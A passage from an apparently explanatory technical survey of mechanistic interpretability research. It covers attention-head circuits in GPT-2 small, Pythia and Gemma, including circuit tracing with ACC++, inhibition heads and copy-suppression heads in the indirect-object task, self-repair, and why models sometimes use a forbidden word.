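|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Gemma-2 2B | 7,086 | 215 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 639 | 154 |
| IOI | Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 |
| Pronoun | Gemma-2 2B | 806 | 7 |
| Pronoun | GPT-2 small | 263 | 28 |
| Pronoun | Pythia-160M | 132 | 52 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | 594 | 81 |
| Greater-than | Pythia-160M | 177 | 88 |

For IOI in Gemma-2 2B, the number of nodes also fell, from 688 to 87. The smaller circuits matched previously published ones about as well as ACC's circuits did, so ACC's extra edges had not improved the match.

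Part of the reduction may come from ACC++'s easier target. ACC selects enough contributions to bring relative attention to zero, which pushes the weight down to 1/n or less. For the English IOI prompts, ACC++ can stop once the weight is below 2.5/n. Franco and colleagues show that one can drop many of ACC's components and still meet the ACC++ criterion, but requiring both methods to reach the same weight would separate the effect of the better accounting from that of the looser target.

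The search removes signals only by calculation on the recorded scores. To test the effect in running models, Franco and colleagues removed or boosted some of the selected signals while the models did the IOI task. This affected performance more than the same changes to random signals, although the residual vectors hardly changed (the cosine similarity before and after was about 0.99). The selected signals therefore often matter for the answer as well as for attention. The results do not distinguish signals that raise the attended token's score from signals that lower a competitor's, so they don't show how much suppression contributes.

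Tracing takes seconds per prompt in the small models and about a minute in Gemma-2 2B, so Franco and colleagues could compare circuits across 3,000 IOI prompts. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups according to which name came first. In Pythia-160M, they grouped by the wording of the sentence, and in Gemma-2 2B neither division was clean. Comparing signals as well as components made the groups easier to tell apart. The same head can thus fire for different reasons on different prompts, so a negative term that determines whether it fires on one prompt may have no effect on another.

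### Can we say what the signals mean?

Franco and colleagues used language models to describe each signal and then test the description. They began with 100 IOI prompts, which gave 13,406 signals in GPT-2 small, 15,316 in Pythia-160M and 22,223 in Gemma-2 2B. For each signal, they searched 10,000 documents from The Pile for pairs of tokens that matched it strongly. One model wrote a short description from the top 40 examples. A second model then saw 20 of those examples mixed with 20 random ones and judged which fitted the description.

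A signal counted as interpretable if the judge accepted significantly more of the top examples than of the random ones. By this test, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The judge's median accuracy in the three models was 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60, where guessing would give 0.50. Earlier researchers had reported 0.76 for features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained specifically to separate features.

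An imprecise description can pass this test. In GPT-2 small, the judge's median recall was 0.85 and its median precision was 0.68, which implies that it typically accepted about 40% of the random examples, although medians do not combine exactly. In Gemma-2 2B, the corresponding figure is nearly 60%. If the judge accepted 17 of the 20 top examples and 8 of the 20 random ones, the description would clearly pass, with a p-value of about 0.004. Franco and colleagues say that the criterion is meant to tell signal from noise, not to measure how good a description is. No human checked the descriptions in this test.

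The procedure is also poorly suited to suppression. It pairs each query-side signal with the key direction that would give the highest score, then looks for tokens that match it. For the repeated-word signal in the example, "John" points the opposite way. The description would therefore cover the tokens whose scores the signal raises and could miss the repeated names whose scores it lowers. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions favour direct evidence for attending to a token and may miss signals that suppress competitors.

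The graphs have a similar gap on the key side. Franco and colleagues draw a key-side signal as coming from the attended token, but ACC++ tests it by removing it from every key token at once. The signal may have raised the attended token's score, lowered a competitor's, or both. We have to check the signal's list of contributions to find out which.

### Heads that do not fire

Both methods start with a token that a head attends to and look for what caused that attention. They can still explain some heads that are switched off. If a head puts 0.9 of its weight on the first token, we can trace that attention like any other, and the explanation can include signals that lowered the scores of all the later tokens. If a head spreads its attention evenly, the methods have no starting point, because no token has a weight above the threshold.

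Neither method directly explains why a head did not fire on a particular token. ACC++ already has most of what is needed, since its attribution formula works for any key token and gives negative values to the signals that lower that token's weight. One could start with a token whose weight is below the threshold and remove the most negative signals until the head fires on it. Franco and colleagues do not report such a search.

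## Inhibition heads that turn a name-copying head away from a name

The tracing methods ACC and ACC++ explain why a head attends to a token. In one case, researchers have also worked out in some detail why a head does *not* attend to one. Head 9.9 in GPT-2 small is a name mover, which copies a name into the prediction. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it attends mostly to "Mary" because four earlier heads write a signal at the final "to" that reduces its attention to "John".

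### The heads that change the query

"Mary" and the first "John" both come before the repetition. A token's vector can draw only on the tokens up to that point, so neither name's key can contain the fact that "John" occurs twice. If the name movers are to use that fact in choosing between these two tokens, it has to reach them through their query at "to". Wang and colleagues therefore looked for earlier heads that change this query, using a technique they called path patching:

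1. Run the model on an IOI prompt, and on a copy with three unrelated names in place of the original ones, so that no name occurs twice.
2. Run the IOI prompt again with one earlier head's output taken from the copy, holding all other heads at their original outputs. Record the queries that the name movers would now compute.
3. Run the IOI prompt once more with only those queries changed, and measure the effect on the answer.

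Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 stood out because changing any of them along this path significantly reduced the logit difference, which is the log-probability of the right name minus that of the wrong one. This difference averages 3.56 in the unaltered model. Changing all four heads together moved the name movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John". Only the queries had changed, so the four heads must act on the name movers' attention scores.

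The four inhibition heads at "to" put an average of 0.51 of their attention on the second "John". Duplicate-token heads have already recorded at that position that the name is repeated, and so have induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one. The inhibition heads move this information to the "to" position.

This account implies that repeating both names can make the model fail. Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned the correct name, such as "Mary had a good day", before the sentence in which John gives something away. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of these prompts, compared with 0.7% of ordinary prompts. When the added sentence mentioned "John" instead, the model preferred the wrong name in 0.4% of prompts. In the prompts that repeated both names, the inhibition heads attended to the second mention of each.

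### Avoiding a word or avoiding a position

The signal could make the name movers avoid the word "John" wherever it occurs, or avoid the position of the first "John" whatever word is there. Wang and colleagues separated the two by recording the inhibition heads' outputs on altered prompts and inserting them into a run on the original prompt. Swapping the two names in the opening clause inverts the position signal. Replacing the names with random ones makes the token signal irrelevant, and other changes invert it. The resulting logit differences were:

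| Token signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

When the inhibition heads' outputs are replaced with those from a prompt about different people, the model keeps 69% of its preference for the right name. When only the position signal is inverted, the model prefers the wrong name, even though the token signal still marks "John" as the name to avoid, so position matters more than the token. Wang and colleagues summarised the table as 2.31 × position + 0.99 × token, where each signal counts as 1 when original and −1 when inverted, and a random token signal counts as 0. The formula is too low in all six cases, by 0.28 on average, so the model also has a slight preference for the right name that neither signal explains. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods,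 nevertheless uses the formula as its reference model of the task.

The position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Altering the position information in their outputs produced at least 88% of the drop in logit difference seen when altering the inhibition heads, while altering the names produced less than 8% of that drop.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the signal encoded the distance between the two mentions of "John", but left the question open. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, found instead that it encodes whether the repeated name came before or after "and". They tested this by replacing the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from altered prompts. In one set of prompts, they changed all the names and added filler text at the start and between the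 two mentions of the repeated name, but kept its place relative to "and". The model retained 93% of its logit difference, measured against deleting those outputs. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", it retained 43%.

In these prompts, then, the position signal needs to distinguish only two cases, and a single number can do that.

### One direction in each inhibition head

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked for that number in the model's weights. They used singular value decomposition to split each inhibition head's OV matrix, which determines what the head writes, into 64 rank-1 slices. Each slice can write along only one direction, so its output is always αw, where w is a fixed vector and α is a number that depends on what the head has read. The label 8.6.2 means slice 2 of head 8.6's OV matrix, counting from zero.

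To find the slices that head 9.9 reads, they used the composition score, a measure from Elhage and colleagues of how strongly one matrix feeds into another:

composition score = ‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖)

Here W₁ is the earlier head's OV matrix, W₂ is the later head's QK matrix, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The results for whole matrices were mostly noise, and pairs of heads known to interact scored no higher than random pairs. When W₁ was replaced by a single slice, one slice in each inhibition head stood out. Slice 8.6.2 scored five standard deviations above the average for its head.

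For a single slice, the singular value cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so the score depends only on how strongly head 9.9's query side responds to the direction w. A slice that contributes little to the head's total output can therefore still have the highest score.

Merullo and colleagues then deleted slices one at a time and measured the inhibition score, which is head 9.9's attention weight on the right name minus its weight on the first mention of the repeated name. The score ranges from −1, when all the attention goes to the repeated name, to 1, when it all goes to the right name. Deleting a head's slice with the highest composition score usually reduced the inhibition score by 7–14%, but it had little effect for head 7.3.

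This is a small fall, but each test removed one slice from one of four heads that do similar work. The inhibition score is also less sensitive than it looks, because it is computed after softmax. If T is the total weight on the two names and Δ is the gap between their scaled attention scores,

inhibition score = T × tanh(Δ/2)

The average score in the unaltered model was about 0.7. If the two names shared all the attention, the gap would be about 1.7. A 10% fall in the score would then shrink the gap by about 0.25 (15%), or 2 points in raw score. The inhibition score can also fall without any change in the gap if the head moves attention from both names to some other token.

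In a further test, Merullo and colleagues kept only the selected top slice of each inhibition head, and the inhibition score fell from 0.7 to about 0.3. When they instead kept only slice 0, the direction each head writes most strongly, the score fell to 0.04. The selected slices therefore carry much more of the signal than the strongest ones, but more than half of the effect depends on other slices.

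*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which splits weight matrices into pieces by a different method, also found that only part of head 8.6's output serves as an inhibition signal. Head 11.10 lowers the probability of the names it attends to. Three pieces of head 8.6's output contribute most to where head 11.10 attends, while another piece hardly contributes.

### The sign chooses the name

If the output of an inhibition slice is αw, it adds the following to head 9.9's raw score for key token j, apart from the effect of normalisation:

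α × wᵀMyⱼ

The slice therefore changes the gap between the first and second names by α × wᵀM(y₁ − y₂). Reversing the sign of α reverses this change, so a signal that favoured the first name now favours the second.

Merullo and colleagues tested this on 200 IOI prompts, half with the right name first and half with the repeated name first. They replaced an inhibition head's entire output with αw and varied α from −200 to 200. For slice 8.10.1, negative values increased the inhibition score when the repeated name came first and decreased it when the right name came first. Positive values did the opposite. So negative values turned head 9.9 away from the first name and positive values away from the second, regardless of which was right. Slices from other heads, and another slice from head 8.6, did not have this effect.

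In the experiment, the inhibition head's attention no longer influenced its output, so the output contained nothing about "Mary" or "John". The output still determined which name head 9.9 attended to and therefore copied, which makes the position signal a control signal. The name itself reaches the prediction through head 9.9's OV matrix. The token signal that Wang and colleagues measured is not a control signal in this sense, because it contains the identity of the repeated name.

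An intervention along a single direction can be misleading, because it may push the model into a state that it never reaches by itself. To guard against this, Merullo and colleagues used values from real runs of the model, swapping those along the inhibition directions between pairs of prompts that differ as little as possible. This reduced the logit difference by 97.5%, where 100% would make the two names equally likely, but changed the model's answer in only 35% of cases. A baseline from earlier work had changed none, and a direction optimised for this purpose had changed 45.1%, so the inhibition directions are close to the best that a single direction can do.

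The later ACC++ results agree with the sign experiment, though ACC++ does not edit the model. Franco and colleagues compared a representative circuit for prompts where the right name comes first with one for prompts where it comes second. Head 5.9 received nearly the same signals in both. For head 9.9, the combined signals at "to" in the two circuits had a negative cosine similarity, so they pointed in partly opposite directions.

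In the earlier prompt where Jack gives Kelly a basketball, the right name comes second. Head 8.6 writes the "second item in a parallel pair" feature into "to", four heads add the same feature to "Kelly", and head 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the features match. In prompts where the right name comes first, this match would select the wrong name. The signals in those prompts had vaguer labels, such as "structural or sequence-completing token".

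### Lowering one score or raising the other

Franco and colleagues describe head 8.6 as suppressing "Jack", but the mechanism they report is a match with "Kelly". Lowering one name's score by 3 changes the ratio of attention between the two names exactly as much as raising the other's by 3. The two changes differ only in how much attention the other tokens get.

| Change in scores | Weight on right name | Weight on repeated name | Weight on first token |
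|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated name −3 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Right name +3 | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Right name +1.5, repeated name −1.5 | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.18 |

In every row, the right name gets about 20 times as much weight as the repeated one. But in the first row, the right name only ties with the first token at 0.49, just below the 0.5 that counts as firing, because lowering the repeated name's score doesn't raise the right name's weight relative to the first token's. If an inhibition signal only lowers scores, something else must raise the right name's score above the other tokens' scores. Head 9.9 has other slices that do this. Ahmad and colleagues found one that gives high scores to names and places and low scores to verbs and function words.

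The match with "Kelly" suggests that when the right name comes second, the feature that head 8.6 writes into "to" adds a positive term to that name's raw score. Franco and colleagues do not report how much the feature adds to each name's score, so it may also lower the score for "Jack".

When the right name comes first, the signal may literally suppress the wrong name. If the signal at "to" points partly away from "second item in a parallel pair", it adds a negative term to the score of the second name, which is now the repeated one. The signal would then act on the second name in both orders, raising its score when it is the right answer and lowering it when it is not. This is an inference from the negative cosine similarity, and only the separate score contributions could confirm it.

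Whether a term counts as raising or lowering a score also depends on what we compare it with. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) described each head's activity on IOI prompts as an average plus three features, one each for the right name, the repeated name and the order of the names. When they split the name movers' scores into interactions between these features, only a few terms were far from zero, and these were the ones Wang and colleagues' account predicts.

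But each feature is the average activity for prompts of one kind minus the average for all prompts. If the two orders are equally common, their features are exact opposites, so whatever one order adds to a score relative to the average, the other subtracts. This split shows that the order of the names changes the scores, but not whether the model started from a neutral state and suppressed one name or boosted the other.

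"Inhibition head" is best understood as describing an effect on a later head, which attends less to one token relative to its rival. The term does not specify which token's score changed.

Name movers in later layers also receive other signals. Makelov and colleagues found that head 10.0's query contains the right name, the repeated name and the order of the two names. Removing either name from the query changed the logit difference by about 0.5. The right name probably comes from the name movers in layer 9, which have already copied it to "to". Head 10.0 can then attend to "Mary" partly because its query contains "Mary", so a positive match works alongside the inhibition signal.

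### Lists with more than two items

Merullo and colleagues also looked at where the inhibition heads of GPT-2 small are active in ordinary web text. The heads mostly attended to earlier items in a list, for example from a comma to the items before it. They were also active elsewhere when the text should avoid repetition. This suggested a test with more than two candidates.

In Merullo and colleagues' Laundry List task, one sentence lists several objects to buy and a second repeats all but one of them in a different order. If the first lists a plate, a pear, a pen and a textbook, and the second repeats the plate, the pen and the pear and then stops at "and then the", the model should answer "textbook". They wrote 250 prompts for each list length they tested, from 3 to 20 objects. The inhibition heads attended to the repeated objects, as they do to a repeated name.

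Varying the output of a single inhibition slice was no longer enough to control head 9.9. It switched the head between the first object and the last, but could not make it attend to most of the objects in between. The researchers then varied the top three inhibition slices together, which gave a three-dimensional space of possible signals. They left out head 7.3 because it affects inhibition the least. With short lists, the space divided into clear regions, each containing the signals that made head 9.9 attend most to a particular object. The regions for the first and last objects were large, and the others lay between them. At around nine or ten objects, the regions in between became small and began to break up.

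The model's accuracy also falls as lists get longer, and Merullo and colleagues think this crowding is part of the reason. To test this, they set the three signals to values from the region for the correct object. Accuracy rose from 64% to 86% with three objects and to about 51% with eight, which is roughly the unaltered model's accuracy with four. Many of the gains exceeded 20 percentage points.

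The intervention shows that head 9.9 can use a better signal when it gets one, and that many of the model's mistakes happen because the inhibition heads fail to supply it. The intervention used the position of the correct answer, so it does not make the model better at working out which object is missing. Accuracy still fell on long lists, as we would expect if the regions become too small to separate the objects.

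Larger models also get worse at the task as lists grow, but more slowly. Pythia-6.9B remained accurate up to about ten objects. Merullo and colleagues did not establish whether that model uses the same mechanism.

### The same heads in another task and other models

The mechanism also occurs outside GPT-2 small. In Pythia-160M, Merullo and colleagues found an inhibition head, 6.6, that acts on a mover head mostly through one slice. Adding that slice to earlier training snapshots of the model strengthened inhibition there too. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella took three inhibition heads for the same model, 6.6, 7.2 and 7.9, from an earlier study. Both analyses include head 6.6, but the choice of the others seems to depend on the method.

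Earlier, in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) tested whether GPT-2 medium, a larger version of the model, uses the same heads for a different task. They first found the IOI circuit in GPT-2 medium, with inhibition heads 12.3, 13.4 and 13.13. Each prompt in the other task, Colored Objects, gives a worked example, then describes three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them.

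Of the 32 most important heads in the Colored Objects circuit, 25 (78%) also belong to the IOI circuit. The mover heads are largely the same, but three "content gatherer" heads replace the inhibition heads in directing where the mover heads attend. The content gatherer heads attend to the question and carry information about the object to the final token. When Merullo and colleagues blocked them from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about what random guessing among the three colours would give. When they did the same to random heads from those layers, accuracy was about 50%.

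GPT-2 medium answered only 49.6% of the questions correctly, although it always chose one of the three colours. Its inhibition heads were active, but they attended to the right colour and the answer in the worked example as well as to the wrong colours. Replacing their outputs with those from another prompt improved the logit difference by around 1–3%, so the heads were slightly hurting performance.

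Merullo and colleagues then made the inhibition heads split all their attention equally between the two wrong colours, which raised accuracy to 81.5%. A similar change to head 19.1, which directly lowers the probability of whatever it attends to, raised accuracy to 78.1%. Making both changes raised it to 93.7% and caused no new mistakes. As in the Laundry List task, the intervention required knowing the correct answer. The results show that the link from inhibition heads to mover heads works for colours as well as names, but that GPT-2 medium does not use it well on this task without intervention.

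The mover heads' attention changed as the IOI account predicts. On questions the model already answered correctly, changing the inhibition heads reduced attention to the wrong colours by 8.7% on average and increased attention to the right colour by 2.7%. If both figures are percentage points, about 6 points went to other tokens. Raising only the right colour's score would have taken attention away from every other token, so the change must have had another effect too. Some of the 6 points may have gone to the answer in the worked example, which the inhibition heads had been attending to before the change. If so, it gained attention because the inhibition heads had stopped suppressing it.

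## A GPT-2 head that attends to a word in order to suppress it

Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small attends to a word and then lowers that word's probability, whereas inhibition heads change where a later head attends. It is one of the two negative name movers in the IOI circuit, and on that task it seems to do only harm, because it lowers the probability of the right answer. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied the same head on ordinary web text and found that its main effect is to suppress words that earlier layers have copied from the context.

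### Copy, attend, subtract

McDougall and colleagues describe three steps, using the text "All's fair in love and":

1. Earlier layers copy a word from the context into the prediction. Here they predict a second "love".
2. At "and", the query of head 10.7 matches the key of "love", so the head attends to "love".
3. The head's OV matrix turns what it reads there into a vector that lowers the logit of "love". (A logit is the number a model gives each possible next token before a final softmax turns these numbers into probabilities.) Other words, including "war", become more likely.

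In the IOI task, the name movers do the copying, and head 10.7 then lowers "Mary", though not by enough to change the answer.

To see how common this is, the researchers replaced the head's output with its average and looked at the 5% of predictions where the head had the greatest effect. These account for half of the head's total benefit to the model. In 80% of a sample of these predictions, one of the ten words the model favoured most just before the head was already in the context, was among the two tokens the head attended to most, and was among the ten words whose logits the head lowered most. In one example, a text about Beijing continues "A university in", and the head lowers the logit for "Beijing" where the actual next word is "Northeastern".

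The head can have this effect without firing in the strict sense. In the same top 5% of predictions, its two most attended tokens, excluding the first token of the text, received an average weight of 0.21. The more attended of the two therefore averaged at most 0.42, below the half that counts as firing.

### Tests on the weights alone

GPT-2 small has an unembedding vector for each of its roughly 50,000 tokens. A token's logit is the dot product of its unembedding vector and the final residual vector, so an earlier component predicts a word by writing in the direction of that word's unembedding vector. This makes it possible to test steps 2 and 3 for the whole vocabulary without running the model on any text.

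For step 3, McDougall and colleagues calculated how the head would change every logit if it attended to a single token. For 84.7% of tokens, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell most. The exceptions were mostly function words such as "of" and "the". In real text, when the head put more than 10% of its attention on a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78% of cases. When the attended token was in the top ten but not first, the most suppressed token was usually another form of the same word, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons".

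The test of step 2 used each word's unembedding vector as the query and scored it against every token's key. The word's own key scored highest for 95.7% of the vocabulary.

That result has a possible flaw, because GPT-2 small uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a head that attended from each word to earlier copies of it might also pass the test. The researchers therefore repeated the test with a query that represented the word just read instead of the word predicted next. In the published version of the paper (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024), the matching key has a median rank of 1 for a predicted word and between 64 and 79 for the current word. Head 3.0, a duplicate-token head, shows the reverse, with a median rank of 2 for the current word and about 1,900 for a predicted one. Head 10.7 thus responds mainly to what the model is about to output.

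These tests locate the minus sign. Ignoring normalisation, attention to token j changes that token's logit by

aⱼ × uᵀWyⱼ

where aⱼ is the attention weight, u is the token's unembedding vector, W is the OV matrix and yⱼ is the residual vector at j. For head 10.7, the second factor is negative for nearly every word, while aⱼ is high because the query and key match. A strong negative term in the head's score for "love" would reduce aⱼ and so make "love" *more* likely. In head 9.9, which copies what it attends to, the same negative term would make the word less likely.

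### How much of the head's effect this explains

Next, McDougall and colleagues reduced the head to the mechanism they had described and measured how much of its effect on web text remained. They made two cuts:

- From each attended token, they kept only the part of the output that lowers that same token's logit.
- They kept contributions only from the 5% of tokens in the context that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and replaced the rest with averages.

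They compared predictions using KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If D_cut is the average divergence between the full model and the model with the reduced head, and D_removed is the same quantity when the head's output is replaced with its average, then

share explained = 1 − D_cut / D_removed

The result was 76.9%. The first cut alone left 81.1% of the effect, and the second alone left 95.2%.

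Head 10.7 scored highest, but the two cuts also preserved more than half of the effect of many other late heads, so a score of about 50% does not distinguish a copy-suppressing head. The score also depends on the measure. When the researchers counted the size of the change in loss (the model's prediction error) on each token, whether the loss rose or fell, the share explained was 45%.

The 76.9% is weak evidence about what makes the head attend. The reduced head kept its original attention weights for the tokens that passed the filter, so the test did not check whether a match with the predicted word could produce those weights. The researchers checked this in a stricter version by recalculating each token's score from only the part of the query that lies along that token's unembedding vector. This preserved just 25% of the head's effect. The share rose to 61% when they also counted related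 word forms and fitted a scale and an offset for each token in the vocabulary. In many of the worst remaining failures, the full head attended most to a capitalised word, so the researchers suspect that their approximation missed some copy suppression, rather than that the head was doing a different job.

### Which earlier heads make it attend to "Mary"

In the IOI task, the researchers could trace the match to particular components. They split the difference between the head's scores for the two names:

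Δs = xᵀM(y_Mary − y_John)

Here x is the residual vector at the final "to", and y_John is the vector at the first "John". Like a single score, Δs splits into one term for each pair of components.

The largest term pairs name mover 9.9 on the query side with the first MLP on the key side. The second largest pairs name mover 9.6 with the same MLP. The ten largest terms all have one of these two name movers on the query side. This fits the three steps, since the name movers write the prediction "Mary" and the first MLP supplies the identity of the word at each position.

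A positive term in Δs could come from a higher score for "Mary" or a lower one for "John". A separate test of the weights supports the first explanation. The researchers passed each of 141 names through a name mover's OV matrix and ranked the scores that head 10.7 would give to all the names. The copied name had a median rank of 1. The other negative name mover, 11.10, gave the same result.

They also replaced what the name movers send to the negative heads with outputs from a prompt about unrelated names. Head 10.7's attention weight on "Mary" then exceeded its weight on "John" by only 0.08 on average, and for head 11.10 the gap was 0.0006. Almost all of the preference for "Mary" therefore came from the name movers.

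However, the match depends on more than the predicted word being the same as the attended word. The researchers split each name mover's output into a part along the unembedding vector of "Mary" and a part perpendicular to it. For both name movers, the perpendicular part contributed slightly more to Δs. The researchers do not know what this part represents.

### Self-repair

If we remove a name mover, head 10.7 has less to suppress, which offsets part of the loss. In a hypothetical case, a name mover adds 3 to the logit difference between the right and wrong names, and a negative head subtracts 1 in response. Removing the name mover also removes the −1, so the logit difference falls by 2 instead of 3.

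This is an example of self-repair, in which later parts of a network compensate for damage to earlier ones. McDougall and colleagues measured it by removing the name movers and recording how much each later component's contribution to the logit difference increased. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 together accounted for 39% of the total increase.

Much of the rest came from backup heads, which contribute little to the answer in normal runs but start copying the right name when the name movers are removed. In the test with 141 names, backup heads gave the opposite result from the negative heads.

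| | Negative heads 10.7 and 11.10 | Backup heads 10.2, 10.10 and 11.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Median rank of a name that 9.6 or 9.9 has copied | 1 of 141 | 136 to 141 of 141 |
| Effect of the copying on attention to that name | More attention | Less attention |
| What the head does to a name it attends to | Lowers its logit | Raises its logit |
| Change when the name movers are removed | Attends less, subtracts less | Attends more, adds more |

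The backup heads show the kind of negative term that Franco and Crovella described. Once a name mover has copied "Mary", its output lowers a backup head's score for "Mary" relative to other names, and the backup head mostly contributes little. Without that output, the backup head attends to "Mary" and copies it. Removing the name movers is cruder than deleting a single term, because it takes out whole heads and changes everything downstream of them. The negative signal also does not seem to lie along the unembedding vector of "Mary", the obvious direction, because most backup heads hardly changed when the researchers removed only that part of the name movers' output.

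The two negative heads also compensate for each other. Once head 10.7 has suppressed a word, the model predicts it less strongly, so head 11.10 attends to it less. If head 10.7 is missing, head 11.10 does more of the suppression. The researchers attribute up to half of head 10.7's indirect effect on the model's loss to this interaction.

Feed-forward layers can repair damage in a similar way. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) describes head 10.11 in Pythia-160M, which comes just before the last MLP. When the researchers replaced this head's output, the neuron that compensated most was typically one that had been suppressing the same prediction and now suppressed it less.

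### Why some methods miss negative heads

Self-repair makes ablation an unreliable measure of a component's importance, because we only see the effect that remains after other components compensate. Negative heads also cause a problem for methods that explain an answer by collecting the components that support it. In the IOI task, head 10.7 lowers the score of the right answer, "Mary", so these methods leave it out, and the resulting circuit overstates how strongly the model prefers "Mary".

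This omission differs from the one in Franco and Crovella's noise rule, which drops negative terms from a head's attention score. That rule could explain head 10.7's attention to "Mary" well, because the score depends on strong positive terms. But their trace works backwards from the three name movers, so it would never reach a later head that acts against those heads. A method therefore needs to keep negative contributions to the output to find heads like 10.7, and negative contributions to the score to explain why backup heads stay inactive.

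### Suppressing a false statement, or a true one

Copy suppression can look like knowledge of the facts. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 small 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model preferred the false answer from the prompt (here "Google") in 96% of cases. They measured how much more each head raised the logit of the false word than that of the true one. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 supplied 33% and 37% of all the negative contributions, which favoured the true answer.

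Both heads attended mainly to "Google" and favoured "Apple" by suppressing "Google" rather than promoting "Apple". A replication, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025), found the same for the heads that favour the true answer in GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B.

Removing both heads cut the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. Multiplying their attention weights on the false word by five instead raised the share to about 50%. Ortu and colleagues changed only those weights, after softmax, so the two heads subtracted five times as much of the false word without attending less to other tokens.

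In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether the heads respond to falsehood or just to repetition. They put the true word in the prompt, so that the model only had to repeat a correct statement. Strengthening the same two heads now made GPT-2 small less accurate, because the heads suppress copied words whether or not the words are true. The model gave the true answer less than 90% of the time with the weights multiplied by five, and less than 70% with them multiplied by ten.

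Their results also show that many of the extra true answers came from prompts where the true answer was part of the subject's name, as "Apple" would be in "Apple Watch". These made up 62% of the original prompts for GPT-2 small. With the weights multiplied by ten, the model gave the true answer in 71% of them but in only 23% of the others, which suggests that suppressing the false word often just let the model copy another word from the prompt.

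### Other models and other tasks

McDougall and colleagues ran the test for step 2 on every head in GPT-2 medium. The two heads that stood out most were among the three that most strongly suppress the correct name in the IOI task. A negative head's usefulness depends on where it attends. In the same model, the negative mover head 19.1 did little in the Colored Objects task until Merullo and colleagues redirected its attention to the wrong colours.

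Copy suppression also explains why some heads lower the word that would continue a repeated sequence, the opposite of what an induction head does. Researchers had treated this as a separate effect. In GPT-2, Pythia and other small models, the heads that did this most on random repeated tokens also tended to suppress the right name in IOI. For the published version, McDougall and colleagues examined Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters and found heads that suppress copied words on web text, but with much weaker individual effects. On IOI prompts, the heads no longer divided into ones that raise the right name and ones that lower it.

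A head that makes the right answer less likely on one task may still help the model overall. Head 10.7 reduces the model's loss on average, although it worsens almost as many individual predictions as it improves. No one knows why training produces such heads. McDougall and colleagues suggest that they may curb overconfidence, correct crude copying by earlier heads, or offset a tendency to repeat the current word that comes from using one matrix for both embedding and unembedding. The last explanation cannot fully account for these heads, because weaker versions of them exist in models with separate matrices.

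Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, looked for helpful and harmful heads without assuming a mechanism. They multiplied each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1 and trained the gates, but not the model, to improve its predictions on a task. They did this twice, once with a slight pressure to open the gates and once with a slight pressure to close them:

- A facilitating head keeps a high gate under both pressures.
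- An interfering head ends up with a low gate under both.
- An irrelevant head's gate follows the pressure, high in the first case and low in the second.

They applied the method to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using grammar, common-sense and mathematics tasks. They repeated each fit ten times. Depending on the model and task, between 14% and 59% of heads counted as interfering in at least one run, but at most 1.3% did so in all ten. Whether a head interferes therefore depends heavily on which other heads are active. We would expect this of copy suppression, because the negative head has an effect only if an earlier component has copied a word.

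The method does not identify negative heads in the sense used here. The gates act on a head's output, after softmax, so an interfering head might subtract the right answer or attend to the wrong token and copy it. Nam and colleagues say their scores show which heads matter but not what they compute.

### When an instruction to avoid a word fails

Head 10.7 suppresses a word because the model predicts it and it is already in the context. Both conditions also hold when a prompt asks for the capital of France and adds "Do not use the word Paris". *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) studied 2,500 such prompts in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 28-layer model. Each prompt called for a one-word answer and forbade the expected word. The more probable the word was without the instruction, the more often the model used it anyway, from 5% of answers when that probability was below 0.2 to 44% when it was at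 least 0.8.

Rana then compared failures and successes among the prompts where the word had a probability of at least 0.8. The instruction lowered the word's probability by an average of 0.90 in successes and 0.19 in failures. Part of this gap follows from defining a failure as a case where the word remained the model's top choice. Yet attention at the point where the answer begins was almost the same in both groups.

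| Measured where the answer begins | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight on the forbidden word in the instruction | 0.012 | 0.011 |
| Attention weight on "Do not" | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Attention weight on the question | 0.213 | 0.211 |
| Effect of last-layer attention on the word's logit | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Effect of the last MLP on the word's logit | +9.7 | +12.4 |

Attention in the last layer lowered the forbidden word's logit in both groups, but by less in failures. The last MLP differed more between the groups, raising the word's logit by 2.7 more in failures. Replacing the residual vector at this position with the one from a run without the instruction had no real effect in layers 0 to 17. In the last layer, the same replacement raised the word's probability by 0.38 in successes, so the late residual stream held the successful suppression. Replacing a single layer's attention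 output changed the probability by at most 0.10.

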